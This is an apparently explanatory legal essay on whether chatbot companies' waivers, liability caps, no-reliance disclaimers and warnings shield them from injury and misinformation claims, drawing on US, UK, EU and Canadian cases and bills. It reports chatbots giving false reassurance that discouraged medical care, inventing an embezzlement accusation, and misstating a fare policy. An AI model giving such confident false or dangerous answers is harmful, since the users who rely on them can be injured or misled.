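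Terms of use cannot waive the claims of someone who never agreed to them. If a woman asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give her father, and the dose it recommends poisons him, her contract cannot take away his claim. The same holds for the killing in *Lyons*, where the terms the son accepted could not bind his mother's estate. OpenAI is also unlikely to recover the cost from an individual user under its terms, because only businesses promise to reimburse it for other people's claims.

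### Injuries caused by products

Much of American law's hostility to waivers goes back to a 1955 car accident. Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed while she was driving and the car hit a wall. The back of the purchase form limited the maker's responsibility to replacing defective parts. Nearly all American carmakers used the same wording, so Henningsen could not have found better terms elsewhere.

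In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court held the sales contract's limitation of liability void as against public policy. It also allowed Helen Henningsen to recover, although she had not signed the contract. As in that case, competing chatbot companies offer similar terms, and the person harmed may not be the one who accepted them.

The claim in *Henningsen* rested on a warranty, a promise about the quality of the goods. Such claims now fall under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales that almost every state has adopted. Section 2-719(3) treats a limit on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods as "prima facie unconscionable", or presumptively too unfair to enforce. It makes no such presumption about commercial losses. The rule applies to goods, so a court would first have to decide whether a chatbot subscription is enough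 like a sale of goods for the rule to apply.

Strict liability in tort avoids even that difficulty, because it does not depend on a contract. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a car dealer had limited its contractual liability to the buyer, but the California Supreme Court called this immaterial to the buyer's tort claim. Section 18 of the Third Restatement states the general rule that disclaimers, waivers and similar terms "do not bar or reduce otherwise valid products-liability claims" against sellers of new products for harm to persons. The official commentary presumes that ordinary consumers lack the information and bargaining power to make a fair agreement of this kind.

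One argument for waivers is that many people use ChatGPT for free, and adults should be able to accept a risky service in return for a low price. This argument is strongest for risks that users understand. A user who has seen a chatbot invent a restaurant knows that it makes mistakes, but cannot know how often it misses a blood clot. The commentary to section 18 leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could trade away some of their rights, but that does not describe users who accept OpenAI's terms in order to ask a question.

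### Injuries caused by services

If a chatbot is a service, section 18 does not apply and the result is less certain. In many states, a clear waiver can defeat a claim for ordinary negligence, which is why gyms and skydiving schools ask customers to sign one. A few states refuse to enforce such waivers at all. Louisiana's Civil Code, for example, invalidates advance exclusions of liability for physical injury. OpenAI's terms specify California law, and the leading California case on waivers concerns a hospital.

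On entering the University of California's hospital in Los Angeles, Hugo Tunkl signed a form releasing it from liability for its staff's negligence, provided that it had chosen them carefully. He later sued over his treatment, and in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release. The court listed six signs that a waiver affects the public interest, not all of which need to be present.

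- The business is of a type that people generally think suitable for public regulation.
- It performs a service of great public importance, often a practical necessity.
- It offers the service to any member of the public, or to anyone who meets set standards.
- It has a decisive advantage in bargaining strength.
- It uses a standard contract and gives customers no option to pay more for protection against negligence.
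- The customer's person or property comes under its control and is exposed to its carelessness.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT to nearly everyone on a standard contract. Its paid plans raise the cap on OpenAI's liability only by the amount the customer has paid, so customers cannot buy real protection. A company that sold cover against negligent advice would have a better argument for enforcing a waiver against users who declined it. Users can also argue that they have little bargaining power, despite the number of rival chatbots, if the rivals all insist on similar terms.

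The parties would dispute necessity and control. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to a gym, because nobody has to use it and users decide whether to follow its answers. Winters would compare it to Tunkl's hospital, because it interpreted his test results and planned his recovery. Medicine is one of the clearest examples of a regulated and necessary service. But Winters also used ChatGPT for geography and the Bible, so a judge would have to decide whether to look at OpenAI's business as a whole or at what ChatGPT was doing when the harm arose. The second approach fits *Tunkl* better, because that case was about the kind of transaction involved. Under that approach, the waiver would be invalid for a dosing schedule but might stand for a bad suggestion about a hiking route.

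Even a waiver that passes this test has to satisfy section 1668 of California's Civil Code, which invalidates contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury to another, or "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a girl with developmental disabilities had drowned at a city camp after her mother signed a release. The state Supreme Court ruled that a release generally cannot excuse gross negligence, which it described as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. Winters alleges that Altman cut months of safety testing. If a jury considered that an extreme departure, the terms would not protect OpenAI, however they were worded.

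Companies could once also argue that section 1668 applied to complete exemptions from liability but not to caps. The California Supreme Court rejected that argument for wilful injury in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025). New England Country Foods sold a barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and accused its manufacturer, VanLaw, of trying to copy the sauce and take over the business. Their contract ruled out lost profits and punitive damages. The court held that parties can neither exclude nor limit damages for wilful injury, but they can limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. OpenAI's $100 cap would therefore not protect it against a claim that it had wilfully harmed users, but the ruling does not invalidate the cap for ordinary negligence.

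The words "violation of law" could make Winters's licensing claim useful against the "sole risk" clause. In *Capri v. L.A. Fitness International* (2006), a gym member slipped beside a pool and alleged that the gym had broken state health and safety rules. The Court of Appeal held that his membership waiver could not defeat a claim based on those violations. If a court found that OpenAI had practised medicine without a licence, Winters could make the same argument. He would still have to prove that the violation caused his injury.

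### Where waivers and caps still work

Courts are much more likely to enforce liability caps when the loss is financial. In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a case about a truck that bounced violently, the California Supreme Court held that strict liability does not extend to purely commercial losses, which buyers and makers can divide by contract. A tenant who loses a deposit because ChatGPT misread a lease has suffered no physical harm, so section 18 does not help. The tenant could still argue that the cap is unconscionable or that OpenAI lied about ChatGPT's accuracy, but those arguments are harder to win, and few lawyers would take such a case over a deposit.

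Business customers have even weaker grounds to object, because courts assume they can read a contract and buy insurance. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), the California Court of Appeal enforced a liability limit against a company that blamed a laboratory for a flawed study of its equipment. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and promises to cover third-party claims.

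A business customer's promise to cover third-party claims may matter more than the cap on liability. Suppose a start-up builds a symptom checker on OpenAI's model and a patient comes to harm. The patient has no contract with OpenAI and can sue both companies. OpenAI's terms require the start-up to cover third-party claims related to its application. If a court enforces that promise, the start-up pays OpenAI's damages as well as its own, until its money runs out. The contract doesn't affect the patient's rights, but it gives OpenAI less reason to worry about what its business customers build.

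Courts also tend to enforce arbitration clauses. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to a private arbitrator, rule out class actions and waive trial by jury, although users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account. The clause also covers claims that arose before the current terms existed. An arbitrator should apply the same law on waivers as a judge, but does so in private and sets no precedent. States can do little about this, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that single out arbitration. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act overrode West Virginia's refusal to enforce such clauses in injury and death claims against nursing homes. Relatives are less likely to be bound by an arbitration clause than by a waiver, since California courts generally do not hold them to a clause that only the dead person accepted,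 except in malpractice claims.

### The EU's ban on contractual exclusions

European legislation settles much of what American courts decide case by case. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member states to impose liability without fault for defective products. It counts software as a product, even when a company supplies it free, so it can cover chatbots. Under Article 15, a company's liability to the injured person cannot be "limited or excluded by a contractual provision or by national law". The 1985 directive that it replaces contained a similar ban.

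According to recital 31 in the text that the Council of the European Union published, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a company cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret the rules. Courts must still consider a product's labelling and instructions when they decide whether it is defective, and under Article 13 they may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A user who ignored a clear instruction to call an ambulance could therefore lose part of the claim.

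Other provisions address difficulties that Winters faces in California. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer should remain liable for harm from a product that it designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

The directive applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, so an older chatbot falls under the previous law unless an update modifies it substantially. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not a purely financial loss from bad legal advice. Another recital excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken that view in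 *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the court held that a reader who suffered a skin reaction had no product liability claim. Chatbot makers will rely on that case much as they rely on the mushroom guide case in the United States, and claimants will reply that the defect lies in the software that composed the answer.

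The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents businesses from excluding or restricting their liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, and UK law also regulates some no-reliance statements. Quebec's Civil Code forbids any exclusion of liability for bodily injury. In British Columbia, however, courts have enforced clear waivers against people hurt while skiing or riding zip lines.

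### Bills in New York and Congress

New York nearly adopted a rule aimed directly at chatbot disclaimers. State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have barred companies from letting a chatbot give substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Injured users could have sued for their actual damages, and a company could not have avoided liability "merely by notifying consumers" that they were talking to a machine. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, compared such a chatbot to a person who makes someone ill while posing as a doctor.

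The bill was broader than the comparison because it also covered chatbots that did not pose as anyone. In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026), the Business Council, a lobby group for employers, objected that a company could be liable even if its chatbot openly stated that it was not a doctor. The Council wanted to limit the bill to systems that claim or imply that they are licensed professionals.

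The New York State Senate moved in that direction when it amended the bill on May 26, 2026. The new text prohibits knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. It keeps the rule that a company cannot disclaim liability by telling users they are dealing with a machine, but it removes users' right to sue. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The amended bill would no longer give someone like Winters a new way to seek compensation, though it might still be a source of evidence.

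LegiScan's *NY S07263* lists no action on the bill after it went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026. It will lapse at the end of the year unless both chambers pass it. Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes a separate law on companion chatbots and children, which New York enacted in October.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would go further. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings and defects. Section 201 would make unenforceable any term that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for the harms the bill covers. Those harms include financial and reputational injury, so the bill could make OpenAI's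 liability cap unenforceable even where state law now upholds it. The word "unreasonably" would allow some caps, and judges would have to decide which.

Section 201 also applies to contracts between developers and the businesses that use their models, which the EU's ban does not cover. It appears to cover arbitration clauses too, because it protects a user's choice of forum. Congress, unlike the states, can override the Federal Arbitration Act. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the law would govern any suit filed after its enactment, even over earlier harm. But the bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and at the end of August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as introduced. It will expire with the current Congress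 in early January 2027.

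## Disclaimers that tell users not to rely on an answer

A company that cites a no-reliance statement, such as "Check important info," argues that the user never had a valid claim, rather than that the user waived one. The company reasons that a person who has read the statement is not entitled to act on an answer without checking it. With this argument, the company disputes only the reliance element of the claim.

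In some ways this makes a no-reliance statement easier to use than a waiver. The company has to show only that the user saw the statement or should have known about it, not that the user agreed to it. This matters for minors, who can cancel a contract but would still have read the notice. The statement may also affect people whom the terms of use cannot bind, such as a father whose daughter gives him the dose a chatbot recommended. If his claim depends on whether it was reasonable for her to trust the answer, a notice on her screen might defeat it.

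A statement telling users not to rely on an answer matters most in negligence cases over false information. It is much less useful against a strict liability claim, which does not require reliance, so in a product case it would count mainly as a warning.

### A bank reference and a house valuation

The classic case is the English decision *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had placed orders for a client on terms that made the agency liable for the cost. Through its own bank, it asked the client's bank, Heller & Partners, about the client's finances. Heller gave favourable references "without responsibility", and the agency lost about £17,000 by relying on them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that someone who gives careless information can owe a duty of care even if there is no contract and the only loss is money. The agency's claim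 still failed because Heller's disclaimer showed that it had not accepted responsibility for the references.

Lord Reid thought a person in Heller's position could decline to answer, answer with a clear statement that he took no responsibility, or answer without qualification and accept a duty to be careful. Chatbot companies want the protection of answering with a disclaimer. Winters's proposed "hard stop" would make OpenAI decline to answer in an emergency.

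The facts of *Hedley Byrne* were favourable to a disclaimer. As *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* points out, the agency's side had asked for the reference on the basis that Heller would not be responsible for it. Both parties were businesses that knew the terms, and nobody was physically hurt.

The House of Lords considered a consumer's position in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990). Jean Smith paid a building society £36.89 towards a valuation of a house. The surveyor noticed that someone had removed the chimney breasts on the first floor, but did not check whether anything still supported the chimneys above. He reported that the house needed no essential repairs. Smith bought it for £18,000, and about 18 months later a chimney flue crashed through the bedroom ceiling. Her application form contained a disclaimer that the surveyor accepted no responsibility to her, and the report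 repeated it in red lettering.

In *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*, reported in Estates Gazette, Lord Griffiths thought that the disclaimer would have succeeded under *Hedley Byrne*. It failed because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 let businesses exclude liability for negligent damage to property or finances only where that was reasonable.

In a companion case, *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council*, the Court of Appeal had held that the Act did not apply because the disclaimer prevented any duty of care from arising, which left no liability to exclude. A chatbot company could make the same argument about a no-reliance statement. The Lords rejected the argument, which Lord Templeman said would "emasculate the Act". A judge must first ask whether the defendant would have owed a duty without the notice, and then whether it is reasonable to let the defendant rely on the notice. The buyers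 in *Harris* won even though the form had also advised them to hire their own surveyor "for your own protection", much as chatbots advise people to consult a professional.

Lord Griffiths listed four matters that judges should always consider: the parties' bargaining power, whether the claimant could practicably have got advice elsewhere, the difficulty of the task, and who could better bear or insure the loss. Suppose a British tenant loses money because ChatGPT misread a lease. The tenant could not negotiate with OpenAI, and a solicitor would cost far more than the chatbot, just as a second survey would have strained Smith's budget. But the difficulty of the task would help OpenAI, because interpreting an obscure clause is harder than looking for a missing chimney support.

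If the tenant had been physically injured, this weighing would have been unnecessary, because the 1977 Act banned businesses from excluding liability for injury caused by negligence. The Consumer Rights Act 2015, which now governs notices to consumers, keeps that ban and requires other exclusions to be fair.

### The American rule for physical harm

The United States has no general equivalent of the 1977 Act. An American court applying section 311, the Restatement's rule on careless false information that causes physical harm, therefore has to decide whether the listener reasonably relied on the information. The rule also covers third parties whom the speaker should have expected the listener's action to endanger, so the father's claim could depend on his daughter's conduct.

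The main California authority is *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990), a California Supreme Court decision unrelated to the Character.AI case. Grace Morales had left Napoleon Johnson, a parolee who had murdered his wife. Johnson told his parole officer, Michael Ybarra, that he would kill Morales if he found her. According to the complaint, Ybarra later told her, "He's not going to come looking for you." Johnson kidnapped and shot her, and her children sued.

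The court held that Ybarra had no general duty to volunteer information about Johnson, but once he chose to speak about her safety, he had to take reasonable care. Two of its points help chatbot users. Where words create a risk of physical harm, the duty can exist even if the speaker gives the information for free. It is also more likely to exist if the speaker claims special knowledge or reliability.

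But the court also required the children to allege that Morales had actually and reasonably relied on what Ybarra said. In their complaint, they had stressed how frightened she was of Johnson, which made it hard to assume she had believed Ybarra. The court let them amend the complaint.

The judges split four to three over the reliance requirement. Chief Justice Malcolm Lucas defended it, arguing that the listener often has the last chance to avoid the harm and may be better placed to judge the risk. Justice Stanley Mosk thought ordinary negligence rules should apply, so that a listener's carelessness would matter, if at all, only as comparative fault, which reduces damages. A chatbot disclaimer that makes reliance unreasonable therefore defeats the whole claim under the majority's rule, but might only reduce the award under Mosk's. Lucas's argument applies only partly to chatbots. Winters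 could decide whether to go to hospital, but he had asked because he was in a poor position to judge the risk.

An instruction to check information does not automatically make relying on it unreasonable. In *King v. Auto Max Corporation*, a 2024 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a car dealer had hired Vernon King to transport a pickup truck. The dealer's dispatch sheet described the truck as "operable" and told King to inspect it, but he checked only its appearance. When he tried to unload it, the truck rolled over his legs because someone had removed its drive shaft. Judge Joshua Wolson left it to a jury to decide whether King's reliance was reasonable, because it was unclear whether the industry expected a fuller inspection or whether one would have found the fault. A chatbot user who was told to verify an answer about a symptom could similarly argue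 that users aren't expected to check more thoroughly, or that doing so wouldn't have revealed the error because only a scan could explain the symptom.

In *King*, the plaintiff had pleaded ordinary negligence, but Wolson treated his claims as negligent misrepresentation because they concerned only the false information. OpenAI could ask a court to treat Winters's negligence claims the same way, which would require him to prove reasonable reliance. Winters could answer that the missing hard stop and the shortened safety testing are failures separate from any false information.

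Scholars disagree about when people are entitled to rely on information. *Curious Incident* argues that relying on a careless statement is normally unjustified if the claimant has not paid for it. That would exclude most users of free chatbots, but the argument concerns people seeking an economic benefit, and *Garcia* rejects payment as a condition when someone's safety is at stake. Gergen's *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* emphasizes whether the speaker invited the reliance. On that view, a disclaimer is evidence that the company did not invite reliance, and a court would have to weigh it against everything else the company and its chatbot said.

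American courts generally apply a narrower rule, section 552, to purely financial loss. A business owner's suit over ChatGPT's legal guidance could test how disclaimers work under that rule. In *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, Schrager quotes a commentator who expects one of the issues to be whether blanket warnings are sufficient.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

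The best-known American ruling on a chatbot's disclaimers comes from a defamation case. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first said it could not open the link he supplied. After further requests, it produced a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and the ABA Journal reported that he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

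Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on May 19, 2025. Her first ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. The test under Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Cason applied that test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and he had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not read the complaint and had no information from the period when the foundation filed it. Cason concluded that such a reader would not have taken the accusation as fact without trying to verify it. The standing disclaimers were one reason among several, so the ruling does not establish that they would have been enough on their own.

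Cason also considered the warnings when she assessed fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason cited OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them as evidence against actual malice. She also found no proof of negligence, because Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He argued that it was careless to release a chatbot known to make mistakes, but she thought accepting this would amount to strict liability. Finally, she ruled against him because he had admitted suffering no actual damage.

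A June 2025 American Enterprise Institute article welcomed the result because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and encourages users to check answers. Walters had argued the opposite in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but". In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman observed that such suits are pointless if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to prevent defamation liability, but he thought the case was too weak to draw many lessons from.

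Cason's ruling is even less useful as a guide to injury cases. A false accusation does not harm the victim's reputation if its only reader disbelieves it, but an injured user did believe the answer, so the court has to decide whether that belief was reasonable. Riehl could also check the facts against documents in an afternoon, whereas Winters would have needed a medical examination. The ruling binds no other court, and similar suits have so far added little guidance. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes one against Microsoft that went to arbitration and another, by the activist Robby Starbuck, that settled within four months.

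### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt won a case against Air Canada in British Columbia after relying on its support chatbot. Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight on November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid full fare for flights to Toronto and back, applied to the airline for a refund and did not get one.

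In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had denied responsibility for what its chatbot said. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission".

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt could not have known which part was right. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

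The decision does not show that a no-reliance statement would have failed, because Rivers mentioned no notice telling customers to verify the chatbot's answers. Air Canada cited contract terms in its defence but never produced them, so he disregarded them. The decision is also a small claims ruling that binds no court, and Hedley (2024) called its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of law scholars.

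Air Canada was also the authority on its own fares. OpenAI has no such knowledge of Winters's leg, so a user has less reason to treat ChatGPT's answer as final. But Rivers's reasoning still applies where a company makes two conflicting statements and expects the customer to choose the right one. OpenAI was responsible for both ChatGPT's label, with its instruction to check important information, and the answer in which ChatGPT told Winters that the tenderness in his groin was not dangerous.

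### Chatbots marketed for health questions

A no-reliance statement is weaker if the company has encouraged people to ask its chatbot medical questions. Under *Garcia*, which involved a parole officer, a claim to special knowledge or reliability supports a duty of care, and a company can make such a claim in its advertising. If OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as reliable, as the state attorneys general allege, that would weaken its disclaimer, much as heavy promotion can cancel a product warning.

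The company's knowledge of its users matters too. In *Smith*, Lord Templeman stressed that surveyors knew 90% of buyers relied on the valuation instead of commissioning their own survey. He also discussed *Yianni v Edwin Evans & Sons* (1982), in which the judge found a buyer's reliance reasonable even though the lender had sent a notice that it did not vouch for the price. A chatbot company that can see people asking for diagnoses and acting on them is in a similar position.

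The company's best reply is that it invited more limited reliance. An advertisement that shows someone using a chatbot to prepare questions for a doctor is consistent with a notice to consult one, but an advertisement that shows the chatbot replacing the appointment is not. Gergen's focus on invitation suggests that courts should examine what each advertisement encouraged people to do, not just whether it mentioned health.

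### Answers that say no doctor is needed

The conflict is sharper when the answer itself tells the user not to seek help. In *Hedley Byrne*, the disclaimer accompanied the references, and nothing in them told the agency that further enquiries were unnecessary. A user who believes a chatbot's reassuring answer about their own symptom has a reason to ignore a general disclaimer that appears in every conversation, because the answer implies that they do not need to check this time.

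A company can reply that a disclaimer should apply especially to confident answers, because otherwise it would cover only answers that already sounded doubtful. This is a fair objection to a rule that any confident answer makes reliance reasonable. It is less convincing when the answer expressly discourages medical care, since the company could train the chatbot not to say such things. Under section 311, giving an answer in that manner can itself be careless.

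Winters would still face a difficulty like the one in *Garcia*. He was too dizzy to walk, and people at his church thought he should go to hospital. OpenAI can argue that these facts made it unreasonable to trust ChatGPT, whatever it said. Winters could answer with Judge Wolson's reasoning in *King* that knowing the truck had a dead battery was different from knowing that its transmission would fail to hold. Similarly, Winters knew that he was ill but not that he might have a blood clot, and ChatGPT had given him another explanation for the dizziness.

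### Chatbots that are usually right

As chatbots improve, people will have less reason to check their answers. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) doubts whether courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight once people trust chatbots and use them in everyday decisions. She offers no data, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

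Checking a chatbot's answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm from acting on it, exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose a clinic visit for chest pain costs $200 in money and time, and missing a clot does $1 million worth of harm. The visit is worthwhile if the chance that the chatbot is wrong exceeds 1 in 5,000. For a restaurant's opening hours, where an error costs $20 and a phone call takes $1 worth of the user's time, the threshold is 1 in 20. A chatbot could therefore be reliable enough that most of its answers aren't worth checking, but not reliable enough for a user with chest pain to skip the clinic.

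Users seldom have the information to make this calculation. Their confidence comes from earlier questions, which for Winters included many about geography and the Bible. Winters could learn little from those about how often ChatGPT misses a clot. A false reassurance also hides how much is at stake. A court that expects users to check serious answers should therefore ask whether the user could have known that this answer was serious.

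Greater accuracy makes users' reliance on a chatbot more reasonable, but it also makes the company's carelessness harder to prove. Cason refused to infer negligence from OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT made mistakes, and a company with a very low error rate would have an even stronger defence. A user harmed by a rare mistake could therefore defeat the disclaimer and still lose the case for lack of proof that the company was negligent.

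## What makes a warning adequate

A warning has to help prevent the injury, whereas a no-reliance statement can protect a company just by making it unreasonable to trust an answer. In a product case, the injured person can therefore admit that the maker gave a warning and still win by showing that it was inadequate. Juries usually decide whether a warning was adequate, although a judge can decide when the wording is clear enough.

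Courts phrase the test in different ways, but they generally look for the following:

1. The warning names the danger.
2. It makes clear how bad the harm could be.
3. It explains how to avoid the harm.
4. The person at risk is likely to notice it.
5. It arrives while that person can still act on it.
6. The seller's other statements do not contradict it.

The cases below involve drugs and medical devices, whose makers mostly address warnings to doctors rather than patients. The requirements for wording and delivery, however, apply to warnings for either audience.

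### The danger, its severity and how to avoid it

Even a very rare danger can need a warning. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the Ninth Circuit required the maker of a polio vaccine to warn people of a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease from it.

An accurate warning can still be inadequate if technical or general language keeps readers from recognising how serious the danger is. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), Carole MacDonald suffered a stroke after about three years on birth control pills. The packaging described abnormal blood clotting, which could be fatal, as the most serious known side effect, and a booklet mentioned clots in the brain. Neither used the word "stroke", and Massachusetts's highest court held that a jury could find the warning inadequate for that reason.

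*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows that a warning can describe a danger well and still be inadequate if it allows the risky method. A physician assistant treating Diana Levine for a migraine gave her the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by "IV push", which means injecting it into a vein instead of letting it drip in with other fluid. Phenergan causes gangrene if it enters an artery, and Levine lost her forearm. The manufacturer, Wyeth, had records of at least 20 earlier amputations. Its label described the danger and urged great care but still allowed IV push. Levine argued that the label should have told clinicians to use the drip, which almost eliminates the risk, and the jury agreed.

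The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to let the verdict stand. It was deciding whether federal approval of the label blocked Levine's claim, so it did not judge the wording for itself. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in dissent that the clinic had ignored several warnings already on the label. The jury could have blamed the clinic alone, but it thought a maker that knew of a much safer method should have told clinicians to use it.

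Drug makers sometimes win because a court finds their warning adequate. The label for the acne drug Accutane stated that pregnant women must not take it and described the birth defects it could cause. In *Felix v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1989), the Florida Supreme Court found the warning so clear that no jury needed to decide whether it was adequate.

### Prominence, timing and promotion

Even a well-worded warning can be inadequate if it doesn't reach the reader. In *Sterling Drug v. Yarrow* (1969), a woman's eyesight had deteriorated after she took the drug chloroquine for years. Sterling had described the risk in its product literature and in a letter to doctors, but her doctor received a lot of such mail. The Eighth Circuit upheld a finding that Sterling should have had its sales representatives tell doctors about the risk in person, since they were already visiting them.

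Whether a warning is adequate depends partly on how soon the maker gives it after learning of a danger, and on whether the user gets it when facing that danger. A.H. Robins stopped selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that could cause severe pelvic infections, in the United States in 1974, but it did not advise doctors to remove the devices women still had in place until 1980. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $9 million to one injured woman in *Tetuan v. A.H. Robins Co.* (1987). A chatbot company would find it harder to justify such a delay, because it can show every user a new warning within hours.

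A seller can also make a warning inadequate by promoting the product too heavily, a rule established in two California cases about the antibiotic Chloromycetin. The drug could cause aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Its maker, Parke-Davis, printed a warning about blood disorders. In *Love v. Wolf* (1964), a woman developed the disease after her doctor prescribed the drug for minor infections. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because of her lawyer's misconduct, but it accepted her theory that heavy promotion could cancel the printed warning.

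The California Supreme Court adopted that theory in *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), after another patient, Phyllis Stevens, died. It held that an adequate warning can be "eroded or even nullified by overpromotion". Parke-Davis had run advertisements in medical journals that left out the danger and had sent salespeople to encourage prescriptions. The company argued that no evidence showed this had influenced Stevens's doctor, but the court allowed the jury to infer that it had, because he had been exposed to the campaign.

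Both decisions come from the state where Winters and many other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI. They mean that OpenAI cannot defend a warning by pointing to its text alone. A court will also look at what the company said elsewhere, and a plaintiff will argue that those statements include ChatGPT's responses.

### Hindsight and too many warnings

The usual criticism of these cases is that anyone can write a better warning after an accident. Twerski and Henderson (2015), who drafted the product liability part of the Third Restatement, make this criticism in *Fixing Failure to Warn*. They had earlier called failure-to-warn doctrine an "empty shell". They write that in many courts a plaintiff can assert that a warning was inadequate without specifying what the maker should have said or proving that it would have helped. By contrast, a plaintiff who attacks a product's design usually has to identify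 a better one.

Twerski and Henderson want a similar requirement for warnings, under which the plaintiff would have to propose a "reasonable alternative warning" and show how it would have reduced or prevented the harm. The Restatement does not clearly require this, although according to its official commentary, imagining a better warning does not prove the actual one inadequate.

They also argue that extra warnings have drawbacks, citing *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), in which a worker injured in a propane fire argued that the labels on the gas cylinders should have said more. The court observed that each added item "dilutes the punch of every other item". Someone who faces thirty warnings may read none of them, or miss the one that matters.

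In *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context* (1997), Rheingold and Feinglass argue that courts have been right to treat the cost of a warning as negligible. Rheingold was a trial lawyer who had advised on the drafting of the Restatement. The paper cites *Ross Laboratories v. Thies* (1986), in which the Alaska Supreme Court refused to weigh costs and benefits after an infant swallowed undiluted liquid glucose. It also notes that defendants tend to argue that too many warnings overwhelm readers after leaving out the warning that turned out to matter. A maker can list the worst dangers first and print them larger, and the paper cites research suggesting that people given a lot of information pick out the few items they need. The California Supreme Court was not persuaded by a similar concern about "overlabeling" in *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), a drug case.

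The overload argument is strongest for a printed label, which has to carry warnings for every user at once. A chatbot can give one person the one warning that fits the question. OpenAI could not reasonably claim that telling Sam Nelson about a fatal drug combination would have overloaded him. It could argue that warnings on every answer would teach users to skip them, but that supports targeting warnings more than omitting them.

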